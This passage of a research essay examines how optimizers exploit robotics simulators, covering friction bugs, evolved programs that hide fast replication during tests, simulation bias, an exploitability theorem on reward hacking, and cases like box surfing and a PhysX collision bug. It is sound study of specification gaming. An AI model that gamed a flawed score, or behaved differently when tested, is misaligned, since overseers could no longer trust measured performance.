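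One of the tasks is Walker2d, a flat two-legged figure that earns reward for moving forward. Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* shows that its feet had unequal friction in versions 2, 3 and 4, with a coefficient of 1.9 for the left foot and 0.9 for the right. Version 5 uses 1.9 for both. With the whole body resting on it, the left foot could push backwards with 1.9 times the body's weight before slipping, and the right with only 0.9 times. Since the change, the right foot slides less and needs more force to move. The unequal friction, which may have been a mistake, lasted from 2018 through three versions. Farama Foundation labels another Walker2d entry "fixed bug" but not this one.

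The entry with that label concerns a bonus of one point per step for being "healthy", meaning the walker's torso is at a reasonable height and angle. The old code also gave the bonus when the walker was unhealthy. By default the episode ends as soon as the walker becomes unhealthy, so the error added at most one point per fall, compared with up to 1,000 points for staying upright through a full episode. Farama Foundation nevertheless reports faster learning after the fix, which also applied to other environments.

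Version 5 also corrected a penalty for hard contacts that had always come out as zero. Users had described a similar problem earlier in the bug report *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, and one asked whether it was intentional. They found that contact forces read zero in the four-legged Ant and in the Humanoid under MuJoCo 2.0, so the reward differed from the one under older engine versions. A policy trained on such a version could stamp hard without losing reward. Other corrections in version 5 affected only the diagnostic values that the environments report alongside the reward, such as a position that lagged one physics step behind.

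### Exploits that nobody notices

These benchmark corrections do not fit well with the view that exploits are free bug reports. Farama Foundation credits none of them to a strange-looking policy. An exploit becomes a bug report only if somebody sees that it is wrong or it fails on hardware, and here neither was likely. Researchers trained on versions 2, 3 and 4 of Walker2d with algorithms strong enough to solve it, and any of the resulting walkers may have pushed off with the left foot and let the right one slide. In a video, that would look like a slight limp. Nobody was going to test the policy on a real robot, because the robot models date from around 2012 and, by Farama Foundation's account, are not realistic.

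People running a search can miss even a gross error. Marc Schoenauer used evolution to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of controlled explosions, with a scoring rule that was standard in geology. The experimenters were delighted with the high scores until an expert looked at the layouts and found chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks that anyone with even slight experience of seismic data would reject. Foerster's team also saw only a rising reward at first, and found the escape by watching the games. Watching is easy with a handful of agents but much harder with thousands of robots training in parallel.

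A result that looks like an exploit can also be correct, so a team that patches whatever looks impossible may remove a valid solution. Babak Hodjat's system evolved a solution to a logic problem, but the solution seemed to have too few rules to work. The experimenters tested every possible case, expecting to find a fault in the scoring, and every case passed. The solution worked by using the order in which the logic engine evaluated its rules.

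Sims expected evolving creatures to find any bug that leaked energy, and even round-off errors. He called this a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator, but not necessarily the most practical one.

### Patches that leave the cause in place

William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, something like a new buckyball. They supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space, where the model gave a very low energy. The physicists patched the model to forbid this, but the next search found arrangements with excellent energies that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Both results occurred because the physicists had tested their model on arrangements that occur in nature, while nothing kept the search near those, so forbidding one bad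 arrangement did not rule out the others.

Charles Ofria, who studied evolving computer programs, also needed more than one patch to fix the cause of an exploit. He wanted to stop his digital organisms from replicating faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and eliminated any that outpaced its parent. Replication rates rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. When Ofria randomized the inputs, organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up replication only some of the time, so that about half might pass the test and replicate faster afterwards. He finally replaced the separate test by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

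Dharna and colleagues report the same pattern for the hide-and-seek agents, which kept finding new exploits after each patch, and conclude that environment design is often iterative. Judging from these cases, a patch that forbids a specific behavior (no overlapping atoms, no tiny bodies) probably leaves other ways to exploit the same fault. Correcting the faulty calculation could remove them all.

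### Why the stories cannot be counted

Lehman and colleagues' collection of 32 anecdotes can't show what fraction of exploits are coding errors. Six of its headings fall under unintended debugging, but the editors chose a "greatest hits" selection from 90 submissions, and the researchers who submitted had already picked the stories they found worth telling. The unintended-debugging group also includes cases that aren't coding errors, such as Euler's method, which was working as designed, and a robot arm that pried its disabled gripper open by hitting a box, which is ordinary physics. Dharna and colleagues curated their 26 anecdotes in a similar way.

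Striking exploits are more likely to get into a collection of exploit stories, and this alone can make coding errors look more common than modeling approximations when they are rarer. Suppose 20 of 100 exploits come from coding errors and 80 from modeling approximations. A coding error that launches a creature into the air makes a better story than a slightly bouncy floor, so suppose the collection includes 40% of the coding errors and 5% of the approximations. It will then contain eight coding errors and four approximations, so coding errors will make up two thirds of the collection but only a fifth of the original 100 exploits.

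Published accounts may also underrepresent bugs. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually fix a bug without publishing anything about it. For example, nobody wrote an anecdote about the right foot of Walker2d. Lehman and colleagues' impression is that surprises most often come from a badly chosen score, not a fault in the simulator.

### What patching has achieved, and when it would be finished

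Defenders of the view can answer that, whatever the proportions, repeated patching worked. Sims's creatures ended up walking, swimming and jumping without violating physics. The NERO team released a polished game in 2005. The StarCraft II challenge became a popular benchmark, and the MuJoCo environments became a standard one. None of these teams had a proof that its simulator was free of exploits, and it is hard to see how waiting for one would have helped.

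This is a good reply and enough for many purposes. It shows that patching can make an environment usable, but Walker2d was usable even with mismatched feet. Every algorithm in a comparison had the same feet to control, so the ranking could still make sense. A team that wants to use the policy on a real robot needs the stronger claim that few coding errors remain for an optimizer to find. Systematic testing tools look for such errors directly. The patching record could also provide evidence if developers kept it differently.

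To test whether a simulator's coding errors are running out, developers would need to freeze one version and log every exploit along with the amount of search it took to find. A falling rate of new coding errors per billion steps, across different tasks and optimizers, would suggest that few remain. If 300 independent training runs turn up no new error, the chance that the next run of the same kind will find one is below 1%, with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to runs of that kind and to errors that reviewers of the policies would recognize. To estimate how many errors reviewers miss, developers could plant a few known ones, such as a wrong friction value on one foot, and count how many the reviewers report.

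Two teams working separately on the frozen version could also estimate how many errors neither has found. Suppose one team finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the errors the first team found, so it has probably found about half of all the errors, which puts the total at about 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. The estimate will be too low if some errors are much easier to find than others, because both teams will find the easy ones.

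Neither Lehman and colleagues nor Dharna and colleagues give the number of training runs behind their stories, so their collections can't provide a rate of this kind. Real simulators also change over time. After June 2025, MuJoCo's developers corrected an error in how the engine calculated forces from a motion when tendons had added inertia. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of playground* lists a fix to the randomization of foot friction for the G1 robot in MuJoCo Playground, a newer set of training tasks. Varying the friction keeps a policy from depending on a single value, so a fault in the randomization weakens a defense against exploits. In July 2026, MuJoCo's developers added moving contact surfaces, which let a body with no moving parts act as a conveyor belt or a treadmill. An optimizer rewarded for speed now has new contact code to search, and a count of the errors left in the old version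 doesn't cover that code.

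## The view that an approximate model stays exploitable when its code is correct

Suppose developers keep such a log for one frozen simulator until they have found every coding error. People who hold the view in this section expect optimizers to keep finding exploits anyway, because the specification describes a simplified system and a search for high scores tends to find whatever the simplification makes too easy.

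### Selection favors overrated policies

The basic argument needs no physics. Let $e(\pi) = J_{\text{code}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$ be the amount by which the simulator overstates the score of a policy $\pi$. With correct code, only discretization error and model error contribute to it. Call the policy with the highest simulated score $\hat\pi$ and the policy with the highest real score $\pi^*$. Since $\hat\pi$ did at least as well as $\pi^*$ in the simulator, rearranging the scores gives

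$$e(\hat\pi) - e(\pi^*) \;\ge\; J_{\text{real}}(\pi^*) - J_{\text{real}}(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; 0.$$

The simulator overestimates the policy it ranks highest by at least as much as it overestimates the policy that is really best. The difference between the two errors is at least as large as the real performance lost by choosing the first policy instead of the second.

An optimizer can exploit a simulator even when its errors average out to zero. Suppose each of ten policies would carry a robot exactly 10 meters, and the simulator's estimate for each is independently a meter too high or a meter too low with equal chance. The estimate for a policy picked at random is correct on average. But an optimizer picks the policy with the highest estimate, which is 11 meters unless all ten errors are negative, a 1 in 1,024 chance.

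Real policies also differ in quality. Suppose the real distances of 1,000 policies vary around 10 meters with a standard deviation of 1 meter, and the simulator adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 meters. On average, the winner covers about 17.2 meters in simulation and 11.4 in reality. If removing every coding error halves the spread of the errors, the new winner covers 14.6 meters in simulation and 12.3 in reality, while a perfect simulator would have picked a policy that covers 13.2. The repairs are worth making, since the robot gets almost a meter farther, but the simulator still overstates the winner's distance by 2.3 meters. With a million policies to choose from, the overstatement after the repairs is 3.4 meters.

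Treating errors as independent is a simplification, and in one respect it understates the problem. Similar policies usually have similar errors, so an optimizer that improves a policy in small steps can move toward larger errors as if they were progress. On the other hand, a policy that covers 12.3 meters is good, and few people would call it an exploit. The arithmetic shows that a simulator with correct code can still overstate performance. Whether the overstatement grows into an exploit depends on whether the simplified model is badly wrong somewhere the optimizer can reach.

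### Simulation optimization bias

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, gave this overstatement a name, simulation optimization bias, and a definition. They were studying domain randomization, in which a policy trains on many copies of a simulator with different masses, friction coefficients or delays, because nobody knows the true values. Let $J(\theta, \xi)$ be the score of a policy with settings $\theta$ in a simulator with parameters $\xi$, and let $\hat J_n(\theta)$ be its average score over $n$ randomly drawn simulators. The bias is

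$$b = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\Big] - \max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big] \;\ge\; 0.$$

The first term is the optimizer's expected score on the simulators it drew, and the second is the best average score any policy could reach over all the simulators the optimizer could have drawn. The inequality follows from Jensen's inequality, which here means that the best policy chosen after seeing the sample scores at least as well on that sample as any policy chosen beforehand.

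The bias is easy to compute for a robot whose floor is equally likely to be rough or slippery. A long stride carries the robot 10 meters on the rough floor and none on the slippery one, where it falls at once. A short stride covers 6 meters on either floor, so it is better on average, at 6 meters against 5. But an optimizer that trains on a single floor will choose the long stride if that floor is rough and the short stride if it is slippery. Its best simulated score therefore averages 8 meters, which is 2 meters above the short stride's true average. This bias falls to 1 meter with two training floors and to 0.75 with three.

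Muratore and colleagues' remedy uses an estimate of how far a candidate policy falls short of the best one. They proved that this estimate shrinks on average as the number of simulators grows, and they used it to decide when to stop training. The resulting policies worked on two real balancing machines without further training.

Their guarantee assumes that the real machine comes from the same distribution as the simulators. This assumption is reasonable for an unknown friction coefficient, but it fails for a simplification that every simulator shares. The selection argument still holds in that case, but sampling more simulators doesn't help, because new parameter values don't add the missing physics.

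### The exploitability theorem

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, published in May 2026, proves a theorem about how models rank policies. It defines two models as exploitable if one policy beats another under the first model but loses to it under the second. A "model" here is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next state from the current state and the action, so the definition applies to both a simulator and the real system.

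The damped floor used earlier can easily produce this. In the exact calculation, a ball dropped from 0.10 meters bounced back to 0.028 meters, while the real ball reached 0.036 meters. If a robot can either bounce like that ball or push off gently to a height of 0.030 meters, the push goes higher in the simulator, but the bounce goes higher on the real floor. A robot that relies on the simulator would choose the push and end up 6 millimeters lower than it could have, even though the code has no mistake.

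The main result is that any two models are always exploitable when three conditions hold. Neither model may be trivial (give every policy the same score). The two must not be equivalent (rank all policies in the same order). And the set of available policies must contain an open subset, meaning that around at least one policy, every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities is also allowed.

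The proof uses small adjustments to a policy. If some adjustment raises the score under one model and lowers it under the other, the policies before and after it are the required pair. If no such adjustment exists anywhere in the open subset, every direction that improves one score also improves the other. Because the score is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, this agreement in a small region implies agreement everywhere. The two models would then rank all policies the same way, which the conditions rule out.

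The 2026 theorem builds on earlier work on reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a flawed measure of what its designers want. Skalse and colleagues (2022) showed that almost any two reward functions rank some pair of policies differently. Their proof relied on the score being linear in the reward, but the score isn't linear in the model, so the new theorem needed a different proof, which also covers the older result.

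The title is slightly broader than the theorem, because an imperfect model that ranks every policy correctly is not exploitable. For example, a walking simulator may misplace a cup in the next room, but if the cup never affects the score, the ranking doesn't change. The paper also gives a less trivial example with three states, in which a single parameter sets the probability of one of two actions. The imperfect model mixes the true transition probabilities with pure chance, 70 to 30, and still ranks all values of the parameter correctly. The policies given by these values form a curve in the space of policies, and this curve contains no open subset of that space.

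The theorem also doesn't cover finite sets of policies, although they may still be exploitable. Skalse and colleagues found conditions under which a finite set of policies always allows a safe and interesting substitute for a reward function. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample to the same claim for models and leaves open which conditions would guarantee a substitute for models.

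The theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions, and extending it to the continuous motions of robots is future work. The condition on the policy set is hard to meet too, because a neural network with fewer adjustable weights than the system has states can produce only a lower-dimensional subset of all possible policies, which contains no open subset. So the theorem doesn't strictly apply to most trained robot policies. That probably doesn't protect them, but the proof doesn't show that they are at risk.

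A more important limit is that the theorem proves only that a reversal exists, not how large it is or whether an optimizer will choose the policy that is worse in reality. The result extends to sets that contain only near-optimal policies, so reversals can occur among good policies too. But if every policy in the set is within a centimeter of the best real score, choosing the wrong one loses at most a centimeter. The authors call their definition restrictive for this reason and doubt that small, rare reversals matter in practice. They also bound the size of the reversals. The theorem is useful for the view in this section mainly because it doesn't depend on where the imperfection came from. Removing coding errors brings the program closer to its specification, but the theorem still applies if the specified model ranks policies differently from reality.

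### Checkerboards in structural design

A large reversal of this kind also occurred outside robotics, in structural optimization. Programs in this field compute where to put a limited amount of material to make a part as stiff as possible. They rely on the finite-element method, which divides the part into small elements, often squares, computes how far the corners move under load, and uses a simple formula to estimate the motion between them. With the simplest four-corner squares, the optimizer tends to fill regions of the part with a checkerboard of solid and empty squares. Díaz and Sigmund (1995) traced the apparent stiffness of these layouts to the choice of element.

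A short calculation shows how the elements produce it. When a whole checkerboard is stretched evenly, each solid square deforms just as it would inside a solid plate. At every corner, the forces from the two solid squares that meet there cancel, so the computed structure is in balance. It has exactly half the stiffness of a solid plate, in both tension and shear, with half the material. No real arrangement of half the material achieves this in every direction. Parallel strips reach half the stiffness along their length but have almost none across it. Real squares that touch only at their corners would have almost no stiffness, because there is no material to carry the load from one to the next.

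The program computes the chosen elements correctly, but they cannot represent what happens at a corner. This is discretization error, and an engineer can expose it by dividing each square of the finished layout into smaller ones and rerunning the calculation, because the computed stiffness then drops. Refining the grid before the optimization is less useful, since the optimizer can then build a finer checkerboard out of the smaller squares. A convergent method approaches the right answer for any fixed design as the grid gets finer, but here the design changes along with the grid.

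### A fish that flutters

In a case from physics simulation, Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, trained controllers for a soft robotic fish with a single motor, which bends a flexible tail by pulling on tendons. They used MuJoCo's fast fluid model, which computes the force of the water on each part of the body from that part's velocity at that instant. The model has no wake, so it leaves out the swirling water that gives a real fish its thrust. They chose it because a full flow simulation would have been far too slow for the millions of trials that reinforcement learning requires.

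In this model the thrust depends on the square of the tail's speed, and for a tail that swings with amplitude $A$ at frequency $f$ that speed is

$$v = A \cdot 2\pi f.$$

A swing of 20 degrees once a second and a swing of 2 degrees ten times a second give the same speed and therefore the same thrust. When Maloney and colleagues let the policy command the motor angle directly, the policy learned a small, fast flutter. A limit on the motor's speed didn't stop this, because the policy could lower the amplitude and raise the frequency. Smoothing the commands worked better but not reliably. It kept 93% of the tail's velocity power in the intended frequency band while the fish swam forward, but only 68% in runs where the gait reversed.

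The researchers had fitted the model to measurements of the real fish over that band, 1 to 4 swings a second. In simulation, the policy with direct control had only 44% of its velocity power below 4 swings a second. The flutter also relied on a second simplification, in the motor. The researchers had trained the policies they deployed with a nearly ideal motor that followed commands instantly and stiffly. The real motor is slow and weak, with a delay of about 14 milliseconds, and does not reproduce the rapid oscillation that the direct policy commanded.

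Maloney and colleagues restricted the policy instead of changing the fluid model. The final policy sets the amplitude, frequency and offset of a rhythmic signal, and a cap on the frequency prevents the flutter. In simulation, 97% of this policy's velocity power was inside the band. The researchers then ran it on the real fish in an outdoor pool, where it came within 5 centimeters of the target in 11 of 22 undisturbed trials and 5 of 8 disturbed ones.

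This fits the view well, but Maloney and colleagues left a serious gap by never running the unconstrained policy on the fish. They gave good reasons to expect that the flutter would not transfer, but without that trial nobody knows how badly the policy would have swum. They acknowledge that their experiments don't prove their broader interpretation, that a policy will exploit whatever its simulator cannot distinguish.

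Early in the project, some combinations of fluid coefficients and mass distribution made the simulated fish swim backward when its gait should have driven it forward. The code was correct, but the fitting procedure had compensated for an error in the assumed masses by choosing implausible coefficients. Correcting the masses from the design drawings fixed the problem. Correct code can therefore produce a wrong sign, as it did with the fitted damping of −40. The software on the real fish, by contrast, did contain a coding error. Its frequency ceiling was 6 swings a second where training had used 4, so every commanded frequency was 1.5 times too high. The fish still reached its targets, so in this project the coding error seems to have mattered less than the simplification that everyone knew about.

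### Contact that lifts sliding bodies

Almost every robotics simulator simplifies contact in some form. Under the Signorini condition, the floor can push on a foot that touches it but exerts no force on a foot that doesn't. Friction either holds the foot still or opposes its slip with a force equal to the friction coefficient times the normal force, which is the floor's push perpendicular to its surface. The normal force and the friction depend on each other, at every contact simultaneously. Castro, Han and Masterjohn (2023) explain in *Irrotational Contact Fields* that the resulting problem may have several solutions or none, and that a solver may stop early at an answer that violates physical laws.

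Mihai Anitescu made the problem tractable by replacing it with a convex one. A convex problem is like a bowl with no false bottoms, so a solver that keeps moving downhill gets to the right place. The price is a change in the contact rule. If $\phi$ is the distance between the body and the surface at the end of a step of length $h$, $\mu$ the friction coefficient and $v_s$ the sliding speed, the ordinary rule is $\phi \ge 0$ and the relaxed rule is

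$$\phi \;\ge\; h\,\mu\,v_s.$$

The two rules agree for a body that isn't sliding. A sliding body has to stay a small distance above the surface, even though the surface still pushes on it and slows it by friction. In an example from Castro and colleagues, the gap is 1 centimeter for a 10-millisecond step, a friction coefficient of 1 and a sliding speed of 1 meter per second. By the same relation, a 2-millisecond step gives a gap of 2 millimeters.

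MuJoCo's contact model, which Emanuel Todorov derived from Anitescu's, has the same artifact. In MuJoCo and in SAP, a contact solver that Castro's group had developed earlier, damping makes the artifact larger than the simple relation suggests. According to *An Unconstrained Convex Formulation of Compliant Contact* (2021), the normal force on a sliding body is the same as if the body were deeper in the floor by $(h + \tau_d)\,\mu\,v_s$, where $\tau_d$ is a damping time. For the soft floor used earlier, $\tau_d$ is the damping divided by the stiffness, or 4 milliseconds. With a friction coefficient of 1 and a speed of 1 meter per second, as before, the height at which that floor starts to push on a sliding body depends on the time step as follows.

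| Time step | Simple relation | With the floor's damping |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 10 mm | 14 mm |
| 2 ms | 2 mm | 6 mm |
| 0.1 ms | 0.1 mm | 4.1 mm |

(A 1-kilogram body settles about a millimeter lower, because its weight compresses the floor.) The simple gap shrinks with the time step, like a discretization error, but the damped gap levels off at 4 millimeters, so a smaller step won't remove it. *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023) shows that the same relaxation can also make a cube bounce up and down when it should slide in a straight line along a plane.

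*An Unconstrained Convex Formulation of Compliant Contact* defends the approximation on the ground that sliding usually happens at low speed, where the part of the gap that comes from the time step is negligible. This defense is reasonable for a gripper holding a mug but weaker for a robot trained on a reward for speed, because an optimizer can make fast sliding the robot's normal way of moving. At 5 meters per second and a 2-millisecond step, the time step alone produces a gap of a centimeter, enough to carry a foot over a low ridge.

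That last possibility is speculation. Castro and colleagues treat gliding as an artifact and describe no optimizer that exploits it. Their most concrete cited complaint is a report that gliding made such models inadequate for simulating four-legged robots. The gap is therefore a well-understood opportunity for an exploit, but there is no documented case of one.

Researchers have tried to remove the gap, and each solution has introduced an approximation of its own. The simulator RaiSim enforces the Signorini condition, but *Contact Models in Robotics* shows that bodies sliding in RaiSim dissipate less power than they should. Castro and colleagues eliminated gliding with a model that computes friction from the normal force of the previous step. A foot that has just landed therefore gets no friction for one step, because it wasn't touching the floor in the previous one. The error lasts for milliseconds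 and is probably harmless in most scenes.

*CENIC* (Kurtz and Castro, 2025) combines the same model with a method that automatically adjusts the time step until the estimated numerical error is below a user-set limit. This removes much of the discretization error, but the friction law is still simplified, so a foot that should stick can creep at speeds below a small threshold. Kurtz and Castro can set that threshold to about 0.1 millimeters per second, which allows at most 36 centimeters of creep in an hour. They give the default in the biomechanics simulator Simbody as 1 centimeter per second, which is 100 times as high.

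### Learned simulators

Some simulators replace equations of motion with a neural network that learns from recordings to predict the next state from the current state and the action. A policy then trains on these predictions. The code only has to multiply and add the network's numbers correctly, which is easy to check, so the coding term in the decomposition used earlier can be zero. The discretization term has no clear meaning because there are no equations for a time step to approximate. Nearly all of the error is the difference between the network's predictions and the real system.

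The phrase "model exploitation" became common in this field after Ha and Schmidhuber published *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* in 2018. They trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a network that had learned to imitate a scene from the video game Doom. The agent found ways of moving that kept the network's monsters from firing, though the monsters in the real game still fired. Ha and Schmidhuber then made the network's predictions more random, which made such tricks less reliable.

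*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) studies a more recent example in much more detail. The example is the Robotic World Model, a network that predicts the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Singh rebuilt the model and, before training anything, checked that its outputs, training losses and gradients exactly matched those of the published code. He then trained new simulators on the published data, 200 seconds of walking from another simulator, and trained policies inside them. He tested the policies in a separate MuJoCo model of the robot that he built by hand. The original researchers' policy walked well there, with 1 fall in 80 episodes.

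Policies from three of the rebuilt simulators scored 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79 inside their own simulators but fell in every physics episode. A policy from the simulator that the original researchers released scored only 2.07 inside it and fell in 10% of the physics episodes. The policies with higher simulated scores were thus much worse, as expected from the selection argument, although the comparison is loose because the scores come from different simulators.

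The recording was the main cause. None of its 10,000 rows shows a fall, so the networks had no examples of falling to learn from. At most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes ended in a fall, while the same policies fell in all 80 physics episodes. The failed policies also reached states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as those of the original researchers' policy. A network's predictions that far from its data are little more than guesses, and the optimizer keeps the ones that raise the score.

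Singh found two defects in the published software. The data file joined ten episodes without marking the boundaries, so 3.5% of the training examples ran from the end of one episode into the start of the next. Including these examples never made a model worse in 32 comparisons. The evaluation code also paired each state with the command from one step too early, which raised the measured one-step error of the released model by 55%. Neither defect seems to explain the falls, because Singh had removed the joined examples and the mismatched commands affect only the evaluation.

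More accurate prediction didn't solve the problem either. Singh made 18 copies of the released simulator and trained each a little further on data from the MuJoCo model he would later use to test the policies. All 18 predicted that physics better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed to walk. Twenty additional training steps at the original learning rate were enough to cause this failure. He also trained new simulators from scratch on 6 million examples that did include noisy and random motion, and their policies didn't walk. That result is weaker evidence for the view, because Singh traced part of the failure to two mistakes in his training setup.

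His audit has other limits. No policy ran on an actual ANYmal D. A MuJoCo model with its own soft contact and gliding stood in for the robot, so the falls show a disagreement between two simulators. The audit covers one robot with one gait on flat ground. Not all the learned simulators were exploitable to a harmful degree, either. Singh compared nine versions of the released model, and the original and its two most lightly compressed copies produced policies that walked, though these still fell in 31% to 45% of episodes.

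## The view that the line depends on a written specification

The three views so far disagree about which errors matter most, but they all assume that somebody can tell a coding error from a modeling approximation. People who hold a fourth view doubt this. A coding error, or bug, in their sense is a departure from a specification of what the code should do, so a program without a specification can behave in ways people dislike but can't have bugs.

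For example, MuJoCo's developers documented that the simulator ignores contact between a body and its parent, so a forearm that passes through its own upper arm is a modeling approximation. If they had never written this rule down, a user could reasonably have called the same behavior a forgotten collision pair. Developers who find that the code and the manual disagree can correct either one. If they correct the manual, the behavior is no longer a bug, even though the simulation has not changed.

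Few simulators have a precise specification. Most have only a manual, a few papers, source code comments and what their developers remember. These usually cover the equations of motion well and unusual situations badly, and an optimizer spends much of its time in unusual situations. Even the change that gave Walker2d's feet equal friction is hard to classify as a correction or a new design, because nobody seems to have written down what the friction should have been.

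Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind took a related position in *Specification gaming* (2020). One of their examples is a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They argued that the underlying problem is a failure of abstraction, which can also occur outside a simulator. The designers had based the task on wrong assumptions about the simulator's physics, and designers often don't notice such assumptions. The designers of a real traffic-control system might likewise assume that its software has no security holes. On this account it hardly matters whether the robot slid because of a wrong sign or a crude friction law. The account explains well why exploits surprise people, but it is less helpful for deciding what to repair.

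### Surfing on a box

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) described a behavior that people have classified in several ways. They trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. The agents are spheres that can move around, grab a nearby box or ramp, and lock it in place. Hiders gain a point when no seeker can see any of them and lose a point otherwise, and seekers get the opposite. The seekers cannot move for the first 40% of each game, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

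After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in over a ramp, and 10 million games later the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers began to move a box next to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter, a strategy the researchers called box surfing.

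Surfing works because the agent's "move" action applies a horizontal force to the agent whether or not it is touching the ground. If the agent grabs the box it is standing on, the box moves with it. With an agent of mass $m$, a box of mass $M$, a pushing force $F$ and floor friction $f$ on the box, the two accelerate together at

$$a = \frac{F - f}{m + M}.$$

A person standing on a crate can't do this. Pushing the crate forward pushes the person backward just as hard, so $F$ is zero for the pair.

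If the specification were "the move action applies a horizontal force to the agent", the code would meet it, and box surfing would follow from correct physics, as it would for a person with a large fan strapped to their back. If the specification were "agents move by pushing against the floor", the code would contain an error because it doesn't check for floor contact. Baker and colleagues' published description is close to the first version, so surfing came from a design choice, and MuJoCo correctly computed how a sphere moves under the force the researchers had asked for.

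Baker and colleagues listed surfing among the "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment" that agents exploited, and listed inaccuracies of the physics simulation separately. In a post about the project, OpenAI, where most of the team worked, also distinguished exploiting the environment from exploiting the physics engine. Other descriptions of the agents' behavior are less careful. The Sociable quotes an OpenAI tweet from the same time saying that the agents had used tools "to break our simulated physics". *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites the hide-and-seek study as evidence that agents exploit simulator bugs. Dharna and colleagues write just as loosely that the StarCraft II agents managed to "break the simulator itself", although the fault was in the software that trained them.

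The hide-and-seek agents found other tricks that are harder to classify. According to Packt Hub's summary of OpenAI's findings, hiders abused the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. If an arena has an outer wall, removing a ramp means getting one solid object past another. A coding error in the collision routine or too long a time step could allow this. So could MuJoCo's soft contact, if an agent pressed the ramp hard enough into the wall. Published descriptions don't include enough detail to tell which of these happened.

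The researchers' known fixes changed how agents were scored, not the physics. Agents lost 10 points if they went too far outside an 18-meter square. Without this penalty, hiders occasionally learned to grab a box and run away with it forever. In a simpler version of the game, agents also lost points for taking objects out of the environment. A ramp could presumably still pass through a wall after that change, but the agents no longer gained from moving it through.

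Baker and colleagues describe no fix for box surfing. The hiders learned to counter it by locking every box before building their shelter. The researchers counted surfing and this defense as the last two of the six stages in their main result, so both stages depend on behavior that other people call a bug.

### A can thrown out of a basket

Zhou and colleagues traced a different failure to a single constant, which makes it a good test of the fourth view. They audited RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of simulated tasks for two-armed robots that runs on Nvidia's PhysX physics engine. In one episode, a policy called LingBot-VA put a 10-gram can into a basket and let go. Within one 4-millisecond step, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 meters per second, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out of the basket with 2.4 joules of energy that had no physical source, and the benchmark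 counted the episode as a failure by the policy.

The failure began in the routine that measures the distance between two convex shapes. PhysX uses a standard algorithm, GJK, which finds the nearest points by repeatedly improving a small set of candidate points. When three candidates form a triangle with almost no area, rounding errors make it useless, so the program discards the triangle and continues with one of its edges. PhysX 5.3.1, the version in RoboTwin, discarded a triangle with corners $a$, $b$ and $c$ if

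$$|ab \times ac|^2 \le 2^{-23}.$$

The length of the cross product is twice the triangle's area, so its square, on the left-hand side, is in meters to the fourth power. The right-hand side, about $1.19 \times 10^{-7}$, is the relative rounding error of single-precision numbers and has no units. The result of the test therefore depends on the unit of length. A right triangle with two sides of 1.8 centimeters gives $(0.018^2)^2 = 1.05 \times 10^{-7}$ in meters and fails, but gives 10.5 in centimeters and passes.

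The basket's wall consists of pieces about this size. PhysX discarded usable triangles, stopped early and returned points that were not the nearest ones. In the episode above, it computed a distance of 26.95 millimeters between pieces that were 21.1 millimeters apart. The next routine used those points to choose a face of one of the pieces and picked one on the wrong side. It then measured the gap as an overlap equal to the gap plus the piece's thickness, which gave 27.5 millimeters of overlap between two objects that weren't touching. Over 99 such events in this task, the median false overlap was 21.5 millimeters, and the can moved less than a millimeter in the step when the overlap appeared.

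The contact solver then removed the overlap within a single step. Moving a can 21.5 millimeters in 4 milliseconds takes a speed of 5.4 meters per second, close to the 4.36 that Zhou and colleagues measured. This part is a documented choice. PhysX treats contact as a hard constraint, and Nvidia warns in its documentation that bodies created in overlap may separate violently. It recommends capping the speed at which the engine pushes them apart. MuJoCo instead removes the overlap over several steps.

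Zhou and colleagues isolated this second part with a stress test that used no robot. They placed the can in the basket at 300 positions, nearly all with a real overlap of at least 5 millimeters. They counted a can as thrown if it reached 1 meter per second and moved at least 4 centimeters.

| Engine and setting | Cans thrown | Median exit speed | Time to remove the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX as in RoboTwin | 91% | 8.77 m/s | 2.6 ms |
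| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90% | 6.86 m/s | 3.3 ms |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 m/s | 1.4 ms |
| PhysX, separation capped at 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s | 16.5 ms |
| PhysX, separation capped at 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s | 169 ms |
| MuJoCo, default contact | 5% | 0.56 m/s | 38.6 ms |
| MuJoCo, contact made 2.5 times faster | 42% | 1.99 m/s | 10.6 ms |

More solver iterations made the throw almost twice as fast because they brought the solver closer to meeting its requirement, which here was to remove a large overlap at once. MuJoCo's gentler behavior also depends on a setting, as the last row shows.

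### Rerunning the same episode with one change

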